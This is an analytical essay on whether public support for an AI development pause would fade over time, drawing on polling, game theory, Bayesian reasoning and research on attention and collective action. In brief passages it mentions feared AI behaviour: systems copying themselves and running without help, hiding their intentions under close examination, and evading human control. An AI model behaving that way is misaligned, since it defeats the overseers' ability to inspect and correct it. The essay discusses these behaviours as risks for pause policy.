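# Would support for an AI pause fade? Fading attention to danger, visible lost benefits, and the reversal of slowdowns

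## The claim that a pause weakens its own support

An AI pause is a halt to training or developing AI systems more capable than existing ones. It lasts for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met, such as developers showing that they can control the next generation of systems. People who call for a pause mostly want time for safety research and for governments to prepare. A pause is the strongest form of slowdown, which is any deliberate reduction in the pace of AI development. A moratorium is a formal suspension of an activity by law, treaty, funding rule or collective agreement, so a pause required by law is also a moratorium.

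A company can pause its own AI development, a state can impose a pause, or several states can pause together. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that his company had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres in the United States. Leicht (2026), in *Press Play To Continue*, counts the bill as a form of pause because the most advanced ("frontier") systems depend on data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a worldwide halt, on the grounds that anyone who built a system far beyond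 human ability would threaten everyone else. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) discusses a plan in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. By December 2026 no government had put a pause on frontier AI into force.

Whose support a pause needs depends on who imposes it. A company's pause needs continued support from its executives and investors. A national pause needs the support of legislators and, indirectly, voters, and an agreement between states needs every major party to keep wanting it.

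Some people who study these proposals expect a successful pause to weaken its own support. After a few years without a catastrophe, the danger starts to look exaggerated, while the cures, profits and products that people gave up remain visible, and pressure builds to lift the restriction early. A reversal means lifting or abandoning a restriction before it has served its purpose or before its stated conditions hold. A six-month pause that ends on schedule is not a reversal, nor is a conditional pause that ends because developers met the condition.

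### Fading attention and visible losses

The expectation joins two drivers that can come apart.

One way a pause could weaken its own support is through fading attention, or a loss of salience. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much weight a person gives it against other issues. It differs from the direction of opinion, which is the side a person takes when asked. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite polling in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That figure measures direction, not how many of the 64% would change their vote over the issue or think of it in a month without AI in the news. Under a pause, the figure could hold steady for years while people came to care less about the issue than about others, and a legislator could then move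 to lift the restriction with few people noticing.

A pause is vulnerable to losing support because a quiet year would look the same whether the pause had prevented a disaster or there had been none to prevent. This is the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed.

The other reason support could fade is forgone benefits, the goods that a restriction prevents or delays. Someone can fear advanced AI as much in the third year as on the first day and still stop supporting the pause because they want the drug that a better model might have found.

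It is debatable how visible such losses would be. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that firms would hardly feel a slowdown because they have not made full use of the AI they already have. It cites Stanford's AI Index, in which 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in at least one business function, but the use of AI agents stayed in single digits in almost every function. It also cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, which estimated that workers used generative AI in 5.7% of working hours in August 2025. If the argument is right, the second driver would start slowly for most businesses. The argument is weaker for investors, since the piece concedes that the prospects of the leading laboratories support the American stock market and a great deal of construction. It does not apply to patients, who would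 miss out on treatments that do not yet exist.

Pauses can also end early for reasons that have little to do with either driver. In the scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock*, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch up with the leader when the pause begins but only 5.74 months two years later, so each side has less and less time to respond if the other secretly resumes work. A government could leave for that reason even if its public fully supported the pause. *Pause For Thought* points out that if America paused and China did not, China would catch up, and that the companies that care most about safety would be the most likely to obey. Domestic politics could also end a pause, and *We're not ready* raises the case of one imposed by executive order, which the next party in power would probably overturn. Unless we know why a restriction ended early, its end is weak evidence that support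 had faded.

### Peter Barnett: restraint gets harder with time

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether governments that come to want restraint will still be able to impose it. Most of the obstacles he describes are technical. Chips could spread to places that nobody tracks, training could get cheaper, or someone could build a dangerous model with no way for rivals to verify that it was deleted.

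In a short part of the paper on politics, Barnett expects the most noticeable drawbacks of restraining AI development to grow as companies, armies and households build AI into what they do. He thinks the risks of continuing would probably outweigh these drawbacks, but that people notice the drawbacks more. Meanwhile, investors are putting large sums into data centres on the assumption that progress will continue. The public may also come to want more AI because it takes over dangerous work, advances medicine or keeps people company, and companies can promise such benefits before delivering any. Barnett thinks this growing dependence and public support would be difficult to reverse, and he expects them and the political influence of AI companies to reinforce each other. However, job losses and misuse by malicious actors may turn people against the technology.

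Barnett is reasoning about a trend and measures neither the dependence nor its effect on opinion. His argument also concerns the time before any restraint exists, and he concludes that governments that wait will find it harder to begin. Whether a pause already in force gets harder to keep is a separate question, and several parts of the argument change when applied to it.

People become dependent on the AI systems they already use. The regime Barnett has in mind bans training runs above a set amount of computing power but lets everyone keep running existing models, and he favours that design partly because it is politically easier. Losing a tool one uses every day is probably much worse than failing to get a better one, so the dependence argument gives strong reason to expect resistance to a shutdown of existing services and weaker reason to expect resistance to a continuing halt on training.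 Barnett also considers a case in which states cannot trust the devices that monitor AI chips. They may then have to switch the chips off in front of a rival's inspectors, which would shut down existing services too, and the dependence argument would apply in full.

A different burden does grow during a pause. Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of given ability with less computing power, and the estimates Barnett cites for this reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Even at the low end, five years of unhindered progress would cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 240. A fixed threshold would soon miss the models it was meant to cover, so governments would have to lower it, monitor ever smaller clusters of chips and restrict some research as well. By its fifth year, a pause might intrude on many more people than it did in its first. Barnett presents this as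 a problem of enforcement, but it looks like a better reason than dependence to expect a standing pause to lose support.

Leicht doubts that the current support for a pause could pass a good one. The American coalition for a pause includes people worried about jobs, the environment, concentrated corporate power and human extinction, and he expects those who fear extinction to have the least say over the details of any law. Moderate legislators, whose votes such a law would need, have attacked the idea, and some Democrats called the data-centre bill "idiocy" within hours. He also expects politicians to pass a domestic measure first and leave the treaty for later, by which time computing power, capital and talent would move abroad. If a pause did pass, its future would be uncertain because its backers want such different things. It could lose them one group at a time, or the people worried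 about jobs could keep it in place long after everyone else had stopped thinking about catastrophe.

### Growing support as the danger becomes legible

In the 2023 debate over pausing AI, people who wanted a conditional pause expected the opposite. They proposed that a developer should have to stop when its system crossed a threshold of danger in standardised tests, for instance by showing that it could copy itself and keep running without help. The developer could continue only after producing sufficient evidence that the risk would not arise. They argued that better systems would give the public and governments clearer evidence of danger and so strengthen the will to pause. A pause that began later would therefore probably last longer. It would also be easier to start, since nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing.

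Critics replied that the costs rise too. What matters for the length of a pause, on their account, is a ratio:

(benefit lost by pausing one more day) / (risk of catastrophe from resuming)

As AI improves, both the evidence of its risks and the benefits lost to a pause grow. One critic guessed that a future fivefold scale-up might automate a further 1 to 7% of a country's economy, in which case even a month's delay would be a huge loss. The proponents were unsure but expected clearer evidence of risk to have more influence, because fear seems to drive policy more than lost income does, citing the Covid lockdowns. They worried more that governments would come to see powerful AI as a matter of national security. Neither side had data on how officials or voters weigh the risks against the lost benefits.

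In both versions, support grows because capability grows, and a pause stops that growth. During a pause, new evidence of danger can come only from accidents and misuse of existing systems. The argument therefore helps predict how much support a pause would start with, but is much less useful for predicting what happens to that support afterwards. The ratio would still change, though. If safety research succeeded, the risk of resuming would fall, and ending the pause would be right. The perceived risk would also fall if people merely forgot the danger, and a legislator reading the polls might struggle to tell the two cases apart.

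Roussel and colleagues put a related intuition into game theory, in a preprint that has not gone through peer review. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of getting there first but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, and a catastrophe ruins both. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. The cost of losing control is C, on the same scale, and it can exceed 1. If its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when

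C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

Here s is the safety level of a racing state (0.85), P is the state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build the technology. For evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with σ at 0.1, the right-hand side is about 1.6. Each state will then keep to a mutual pause if it thinks losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. A companion formula gives the ratio at which a state would pause even while its rival raced, which is about 8.9 with the same values. Below 1.6 both states race, and between 1.6 and 8.9 the pause holds only while each side trusts the other.

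The authors also argue that the perceived danger of AI is rising. They cite the March 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures that asked for a six-month pause, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the May 2024 agreement by eleven countries and the European Union to link their AI safety institutes. They also list President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety, which his successor revoked in January 2025. All of this evidence comes from years when AI improved quickly, so it fits the view that support grows as AI becomes more capable, but it doesn't show what would happen to support if AI stopped improving.

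The model has a consequence that Roussel and colleagues do not draw out for durability, the length of time a restriction stays in force and people obey it. They acknowledge that decisions depend on the perceived C. Suppose perceived C is 10 when a pause begins and falls to 5 after five quiet years. A pause that each state would have kept on its own now depends on trust, though nothing has happened except that time has passed. If perceived C falls further, to 1.5, the pause ends. The model cannot show whether perceptions change like that, because it treats C as fixed and gives each state one move. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs, repeated play and the four-year American election cycle to later work.

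### Matthew Barnett: a pause that nobody can end

A third group fears the opposite, that a pause would last too long. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, sorts past moratoria into those that authorities lifted quickly, such as the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research, and those that became indefinite bans, such as the ones on human cloning. He thinks an AI pause could well become indefinite too. He estimates a 10% to 50% chance that society will adopt legal restrictions that have no fixed expiry date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

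He sees several ways an indefinite ban could come about. Governments might legislate one outright, or they might keep extending a temporary ban, as Germany did after 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became part of a complete phase-out. Regulators might also tighten the rules until they amounted to a ban, as he thinks happened with nuclear power in the United States.

He thinks a pause would be extended by default, mainly because of the exit condition. If developers must prove a system safe, and the main worry is that it might hide its intentions even under close examination, he doubts that anyone will meet the standard for decades. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so ending it would cause a sudden jump in capability that grows with the length of the pause. A society that could see the jump coming might prefer to wait again. People with other motives,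 such as protecting jobs or keeping things as they are, could take over the restriction. A ban can outlast the public attention and fear that produced it, because it stays in place unless someone works to end it.

Some of what he describes would be a pause working as intended. If a halt continues because nobody has met the condition for ending it, the dispute is over whether that condition is reasonable. Readers who replied to him in 2023 raised other objections. One expected governments to give up a pause rather than accept the intrusive surveillance he thinks a long one would need. Another said research could continue during a moratorium and experts could clear particular kinds of system as they proved safe.

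His own essay also gives a strong reason to expect a pause to collapse. A country that defied it and built advanced AI might become richer than the rest of the world combined. He compares the temptation to that of becoming a tax haven, which governments have failed to eliminate even though the rewards are much smaller. So he expects national laws to last but international agreements to break down easily. His probabilities are personal judgements, and his division of moratoria into quickly lifted and permanent ones omits a restriction that lasted twenty years and then ended.

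### What each position would lead one to see

If attention fades, then in the years after a restriction begins and nothing goes wrong, people should mention the danger less often, rank it lower among their concerns and perhaps rate it as less likely. An accident should revive their attention. The share who favour the restriction when asked might barely change throughout. If visible losses weaken support, the demand for repeal should come from the people who bear those losses, be loudest where the lost benefits have no substitute, and grow even among people who are as afraid as before.

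Peter Barnett's argument implies that resistance to new restraints rises as AI use grows, so the countries and industries that depend most on AI object most. If support follows capability, concern should climb with each visible advance or incident and level off when progress stops. This can be true before a pause even if attention fades during one. Matthew Barnett's position is the easiest to check against history. If he is right, the record should show that governments renew temporary restrictions more often than they let them lapse, and that the restrictions last long after public interest has gone.

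No government has paused frontier AI development, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Formal theory can be used to derive what a reasonable person should conclude from years without a catastrophe, and who stands to gain from saying otherwise. Laboratory experiments on rare events and near misses (events that could have been disasters but were not) show what people actually conclude, though usually over minutes. Studies of behaviour after real disasters, and after successful prevention, cover years and involve real stakes. Some moratoria on other technologies were reversed and others held, though the benefits at stake were often smaller than those people expect from AI. Surveys about AI cover the relevant people and subject, but were mostly conducted while development was advancing rapidly. The slowdowns that AI companies have tried are the closest cases, but they have tended to last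 for weeks.

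## Theory: what people should and do conclude from years without a catastrophe

How far quiet years under a pause should change a supporter's mind is a question about probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

new odds of danger = old odds of danger × (chance of a quiet year if AI is dangerous) / (chance of a quiet year if AI is harmless)

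When a quiet year was about as likely either way, the fraction is close to 1 and the belief should barely move.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a voter initially thinks AI is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. Dangerous AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year without a pause and a 1% chance with one, while harmless AI has no chance of causing one. Under a pause, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is therefore 99% if AI is dangerous and 100% if it is harmless, so each such year multiplies the odds that AI is dangerous by 0.99. After three such years, the voter should think there is a 49% chance that AI is dangerous, and after ten, a 47% chance.

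A voter who forgets that the pause was in force multiplies the odds that AI is dangerous by 0.9 each year, because dangerous AI without a pause would have had a 90% chance of causing no catastrophe that year. Her belief in the danger falls to 42% after three years and 26% after ten. Her arithmetic is correct, but she has used the risk without a pause instead of the risk under one.

Her inference error is a case of the preparedness paradox. *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a critic who made the same error about the ozone layer. The critic called the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer exaggerated because the disaster never came, but left out the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut the use of ozone-depleting substances. The post claims more generally that the more people believe a warning beforehand, the less they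 credit it afterwards. The same is true of the AI example. If AI is dangerous and nobody acts on the warning, the chance of a quiet decade is only 35%, so a quiet decade would be good evidence that the warning was wrong. Under a pause the chance is 90%, so a quiet decade would be much weaker evidence, and under a perfect pause it would be no evidence at all.

The voter who remembers the pause also becomes slightly less worried. No number of quiet years can raise her belief in the danger, so supporters of a pause can't point to those years as proof that they were right. Opponents can fairly complain that the claim is hard to test during a pause.

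### Deciding whether to keep the pause

Support also depends on what the pause costs. Put the loss from a catastrophe at 100, in the same units as the benefits people give up. If AI is dangerous, the pause cuts the yearly risk by 9 percentage points. A simple rule is to support another year of it as long as

belief in danger × 0.09 × 100 > benefit forgone that year

At the start, the left-hand side is 4.5 for both voters. It then falls at very different speeds.

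| Quiet years | Belief if she remembers the pause | Expected loss avoided per year | Belief if she forgets it | Expected loss avoided per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 4.5 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 49% | 4.4 | 42% | 3.8 |
| 7 | 48% | 4.3 | 32% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 47% | 4.3 | 26% | 2.3 |

If the pause's forgone benefits are worth 3 a year, the forgetful voter turns against it in year 7, while the voter who remembers would support it until year 69. If they are worth 4 a year, the forgetful voter turns against it in year 3, and the voter who remembers would support it until year 23.

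The rule also separates the effects of fading belief and visible losses. Suppose the voter remembers the pause perfectly, but the forgone benefit starts at 3 and grows by 5% a year, perhaps because the models banned by the pause would have kept getting more useful. She stops supporting the pause in year 8, when she still thinks the danger is 48% likely. She has made no error, and a survey about danger alone would show almost no change in her views. Reminding her of the risk wouldn't win her back, though providing the lost benefits some other way might. If she also forgot the pause, she would stop supporting it in year 4.

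Forgetful supporters abandon the pause at different times, depending on their initial views of the danger. With the cost at 3, someone who was 90% sure of the danger supports the pause until year 28. Someone who began at 50% but puts the loss at 1,000, because she is thinking of human extinction, supports it until year 32. So a pause loses its half-convinced supporters to this error long before its committed ones, and a legislative majority probably needs the half-convinced.

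Both voters so far assumed that the pause works. A more realistic voter might give it an even chance of working, and think that if it doesn't, dangerous AI still carries a 10% yearly risk. After ten years without a catastrophe, she should lower her estimate that AI is dangerous from 50% to 39%. But she should also be 72% sure that, if AI is dangerous, the pause has been reducing the risk. The expected loss that the pause avoids each year therefore rises from 2.25 to 2.5. She is less afraid than before but has slightly more reason to keep the pause, so a drop in fear doesn't necessarily mean a weaker case for the policy.

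This analysis treats each year separately. It leaves out safety research, which might justify ending a pause, and the jump in capability that could follow a long pause. It also assumes that people know the risks to within a percentage point, which nobody does.

### When quiet is real evidence

Years without a catastrophe should sometimes reassure people. The clearest case is a pause that leaves existing models running, since people keep using those models and could be harmed by them. Suppose a voter thinks it equally likely that existing models are safe or that they carry a 10% yearly chance of catastrophe. After ten years without one, she should put the probability that they are dangerous at 26%. How much she should then relax about more capable systems depends on how closely their dangers resemble those of existing models. If she worries about abilities that existing models lack, such as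 evading human control, their record should reassure her little. Ten years of unrestrained development in another country without a catastrophe would be better evidence.

The absence of smaller accidents is also evidence. Suppose dangerous AI would cause a serious but limited accident in 30% of years even under a pause, independently of any catastrophe, and harmless AI would cause none. Three years without an accident or a catastrophe should then lower her belief that AI is dangerous from 50% to about 25%. Supporters who expect small accidents before large ones should therefore lose some confidence if the small ones don't come during a pause.

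Prevention can also produce evidence that the danger is real. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, an essay on a personal website, compares two civilisations that face asteroids. One detects and deflects them, so it keeps seeing that they are real. The other does nothing and, if it survives, concludes that its neglect was wise. A halt on AI training differs from deflecting asteroids because it stops the dangerous systems from being made, which leaves nothing to detect. A pause that included continued testing of existing models for dangerous behaviour would be closer to the first civilisation's approach.

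The essay also applies to the years without a catastrophe before a pause. If the feared event is extinction, anyone alive to look back will find that it hasn't happened, however great the risk was. People disagree about how far survivors should discount this record as evidence of safety, since they were still less likely to survive if the risk was high. The problem mostly goes away for catastrophes that many people would survive.

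### Judging danger by what comes to mind

Few voters estimate risk by multiplying odds. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words are easier to search for by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 people picked first place for most of the letters. The median guess was that first place was twice as common. In related studies, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

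People also use the shortcut for things they have to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman asked 118 people how many different committees of a given size ten people could form. There are as many committees of eight as of two, since each choice of two members leaves out a group of eight. Yet the median guesses fell as the committees got larger. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that small committees are easier to picture. They thought people judge one-off events in a similar way, for example estimating a politician's chance of losing an election from the ways they can imagine him losing support. A catastrophe from advanced AI has no past examples to recall, so its perceived likelihood may depend heavily on how easily people can picture one. Picturing one probably gets harder after some years without AI in the headlines.

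Tversky and Kahneman stressed that the shortcut usually works, because frequent events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads during a pause, which makes catastrophes rarer without making the systems that nobody has trained any safer. Someone who relies on availability judges the danger only by how rare catastrophes have been, so she will behave much like the forgetful voter, even if she knows that a pause is in force.

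The letter experiment is weaker support for this than it first appears. By the word count that Tversky and Kahneman used, only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, and they chose all five of their test letters from those eight. For the other consonants, the answer that comes easily, first place, is correct. The experiment shows that the shortcut can mislead when the words that come to mind most easily are not the most common, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

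Researchers have also long disputed whether "easily" refers to how many examples people retrieve or to how hard the retrieving feels. *Ease of retrieval as information* (Schwarz et al., 1991) tested the two against each other. People who had to recall twelve occasions when they had been assertive, which is difficult, rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six. If risk judgements worked like that, a campaign that asked people to think of a dozen ways AI could go wrong might leave them calmer than one that asked for three.

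That result has since failed to replicate in a large project. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a post on Replication Index, a blog that scrutinises psychological research, describes how the project repeated twelve experiments on a large, nationally representative sample and replicated all but the assertiveness study. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018), however, had pooled 582 effect sizes from 263 ease-of-retrieval studies and reported evidence for the effect. This surprised the blogger, who had heard that failed replications often went unpublished. Since the dispute concerns the feeling of ease, it does little to weaken the simpler idea that people give less weight to dangers they can't readily bring to mind, but the twelve-examples finding is too uncertain to design a pause campaign around.

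Availability can also reduce concern directly. The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, an essay on why people neglect disasters, describes people who hear of a risk and immediately think of times when officials exaggerated one. If a pause passed without a catastrophe, people could remember it as another false alarm and find the next warning harder to believe.

### Experience, worry and attention

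Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, puts more emphasis on personal experience. She tried to explain why global warming alarmed scientists so much more than the public. She argued that people who learn about a risk by living with it keep updating their impression of it, giving recent events more weight than old ones. A rare disaster usually hasn't happened recently, so on average people give it too little weight, though they give it too much just after it happens. The laboratory findings on rare events that support this account come mostly from repeated choices for small sums of money.

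Weber's example is vaccination. A parent who reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine may refuse it. A doctor knows the same figure but also remembers thousands of injections that went well, and recommends it. People who use existing AI every day without harm are in the doctor's position, and they could come to feel just as calm about systems nobody has used. Weber also cites evidence that familiarity makes technical experts rate the risk of nuclear power much lower than the public does. But she expects scientists to rely more than other people on statistics and models, so it is unclear whether AI experts and officials would stay concerned longer than voters or lose their concern sooner.

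In this account, a year without a catastrophe lowers concern whether or not a pause prevented one. If each such year reduced a person's remaining worry by a tenth (another invented number), about a third would be left after ten years. One bad accident would bring much of the worry back at once.

Weber adds that worry about one threat may crowd out worry about another. The Association for Psychological Science credits the phrase "finite pool of worry" to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. Weber's main evidence comes from a decision exercise in which Argentine farmers rated their worry about politics, weather and climate, input prices and crop prices from 0 to 10. After they received a forecast of unfavourable weather for the coming season, their worry about climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although nothing had changed in politics. Farmers who worried more about climate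 also tended to worry less about politics, with correlations of about −0.5. Weber sees the same effect in the American public, whose concern about the environment seemed to fall after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

If new worries displace old ones, any war, recession or epidemic during an AI pause would reduce concern about AI. The evidence for this is thin, though. Weber reports that worry about politics fell but not how worry about prices changed, and the September 11 case has no comparison group.

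The Covid-19 pandemic offered a better test because it gave whole countries a large new worry at once. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, used surveys, Twitter and news coverage to measure attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China (*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, 2023). As the pandemic took up more attention and caused more worry, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. The team concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

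Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) got a similar result in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*. They surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. Three of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly, and the fourth fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Over roughly the same period, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. In June 2020, 55% of the sample called climate change a bigger threat to the world than Covid-19, and 33% said the reverse.

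Applied to AI, these results suggest that a rival crisis would push a pause out of the news without making people think AI was safe. But the British study covers only 14 months, and a pause might last ten years. Evensen and colleagues also suggest that climate change had become a permanent worry for many people, and AI has had much less time to become one. They found no significant correlation between having heard about wildfires, floods or climate protests and changes in how serious people thought climate change was. If concern about AI were that stable, an AI accident might not raise it much, and a revival after one would be less certain than Weber's account implies.

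The nearest evidence about AI itself comes from experiments on whether worrying about one of its dangers reduces worry about another. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports online experiments in the United States and Britain, with more than 10,000 participants according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. Accounts of AI as a threat to human existence made participants more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, takes this as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open whether regulators, funders and institutions can be distracted. Parliamentary time and regulators' budgets are limited, so one danger might crowd out the other more among elites than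 among the public.

Weber describes one more habit that could hurt a pause, the single action bias. People who worry about a risk tend to take one precaution, feel better and stop there. In the early 1990s, farmers concerned about global warming changed their production methods, changed their pricing or lobbied for government action, but hardly ever did more than one of these. Radiologists often stop searching an X-ray once they have found one lesion. Weber also cites farmers who bought less crop insurance if they could store grain, but they may simply have needed it less.

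For AI, the single action would be the pause. Enacting it might relieve the fear that led to it, even though the pause would still need inspectors, safety research and computing thresholds that governments keep lowering as training gets cheaper. People would still believe in the danger but think somebody was dealing with it.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that boredom helps move American public attention to most domestic problems through five stages, largely regardless of how bad the problem is at the time.

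In the first stage, the problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention. The second stage begins when a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that they can solve the problem soon. An AI pause would most likely pass at this stage, when enthusiasm is high and few people have looked closely at the downsides.

In the third stage, people realise that a solution would take large sacrifices, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit millions. Downs's example was the car, which causes smog and congestion but also gives its owners mobility. Under an AI pause, people would notice the forgone benefits at this stage, which Downs placed before they lose interest.

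Interest declines in the fourth stage because of what people learned in the third. Some get discouraged, some feel threatened by the subject and suppress it, and others get bored. By then a newer problem is usually in its second stage. The forgetful voter stops believing in the danger, but Downs's citizen may believe in it as much as ever and prefer not to think about it. *From catastrophic to concrete*, by the Centre for Future Generations and two organisations that work on public engagement, describes a reaction to AI campaigns similar to that of the people who feel threatened. It argues that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death.

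In the fifth stage, the problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals of interest. The agencies and programmes created in the second stage almost always survive and continue to have some effect. A pause could survive in the same way, which is close to what Matthew Barnett fears. However, a bare prohibition on training might have fewer people whose jobs depend on keeping it than an agency does.

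Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if it had three features: most people suffer from it much less than some minority does, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not exciting, or no longer is. The risk of an AI catastrophe fits the first feature awkwardly. It threatens everyone but has hurt almost nobody yet, so even fewer people have daily reasons to care than Downs had in mind. The second feature fits, since AI plainly benefits powerful groups. The third could follow from a pause itself, because much of the public interest in AI comes from the release of new systems, and a pause would remove that source of news. Widespread job losses from existing AI might hold attention in a way that a hypothetical catastrophe could not.

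Downs relied on his own observation and did not measure attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea by counting the 2,071 recorded creations, replacements and abolitions of American federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it, which fits Downs's claim that old problems keep more attention than undiscovered ones. The paper also compared these peaks with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Public concern and government activity peaked in the same decade in seven of twelve areas, and government activity peaked a decade later in four.

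The figures are less conclusive than they look. Abolishing an agency counts as activity, so a wave of repeals would look like government interest, though Peters and Hogwood note that the number of new agencies was also higher after the peaks. Their five areas exclude housing, although it also peaked in the 1940s, and housing activity was about the same after the peak as before. Ten-year periods are too long to show whether attention lasted two years or eight. Peters and Hogwood also warn that wars and energy crises don't follow the cycle in the same way, because events keep forcing them on the public. An AI pause that worked would have no such events to sustain support for it.

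Downs's own example, the environment, is better evidence about a pause than any of the counts. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, reviewed a decade of polls and found that people had largely stopped naming pollution as the country's biggest problem but still supported environmental protection. *The Countryside in 1980* (Clifford and Lowe, 1980) described the same pattern in Britain, where the widespread alarm of around 1970 had died down but support for the environmental movement stayed strong. Environmental damage kept happening, though, whereas a pause might prevent the harm it guards against, so support for a pause may not last as well.

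## Theory: who gains and who loses politically from prevention

Widespread support that is no longer urgent, like support for environmental protection after 1970, can keep a law in force as long as nobody works hard to repeal it. Whether anybody does depends on who loses from the law and whether those who gain from it will defend it.

Prevention has few natural defenders. If a pause prevented a catastrophe, nobody could list the people it had saved, because everyone would have had a lower chance of dying without noticing it. But those who lose from a pause know who they are. An AI developer can estimate the revenue from the model it did not train, a chipmaker can count its cancelled orders, and a construction firm can see its empty site.

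### Olson: why large groups stay quiet

The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), gave a general reason why many people with a small stake each tend to lose to a few people with a large one. A shared benefit such as a law reaches everyone in the group, including those who did nothing to get it, and one person's contribution rarely decides the outcome. A self-interested member of a large group will therefore leave the work to others, even if every member agrees on the goal and how to reach it. Olson allowed two exceptions, when people are forced to contribute, as in a trade union with compulsory membership, and when the organisation offers contributors a separate reward that nobody else gets.

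An invented example shows how lopsided the result can be. Suppose a pause is worth $1,000 to each of 100 million voters and costs one AI company $10 billion, a tenth of what the voters gain together, and that every $50 spent on lobbying shifts the chance of keeping the pause by one in 20 million in the spender's favor. A voter who gives $50 can expect to gain five-thousandths of a cent herself, although her gift is worth $5,000 to all the voters together. Even if she valued the pause a hundred times more because she feared for her life, she could expect to gain only half a cent. The company can spend $10 million, shift the chance by one percentage point and expect to gain $100 million.

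Small groups are different because one member's share of the benefit may be large enough to make contributing worthwhile. Olson thought that such groups usually do less than would be best for all their members, and that the largest members tend to contribute more than their share. Much of the AI money in the American midterm elections of November 2026 came from such groups. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants more government oversight of AI, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. So organised money can also support restrictions, though Public First Action's stated aim is oversight,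 which is much less than a pause. A restriction whose defence depended on one large donor would be at risk if that donor's interests changed.

Olson's argument also applies to many of the people who lose from a pause. The patients whom an undiscovered drug would have cured in ten years' time are as numerous and unorganised as the people the pause protects, so they won't lobby for repeal either. AI companies will lobby for it, and they may well claim to speak for those patients.

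The argument is weaker for campaigners who want a pause on moral grounds. Olson wrote that his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic and religious groups. People who worry about everyone's survival, including that of people not yet born, may organise even though it is not in their individual interest. Olson's theory is little help in predicting whether they would keep it up through ten quiet years.

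### Wilson's table

The political scientist James Q. Wilson did not think that organised losers always win. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which he edited, he sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. *Models of Regulation*, DeLong's 1982 review of the book, lists the four kinds of politics that result, and Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* gives an example of each.

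| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costs fall on a few | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| Costs fall on many | Client politics (river and harbour projects) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

An AI pause looks at first like entrepreneurial politics, since a few companies would bear the losses and everyone would become safer. The "entrepreneur" is the politician or campaigner who has to rouse a large, mostly inattentive public against an organised industry.

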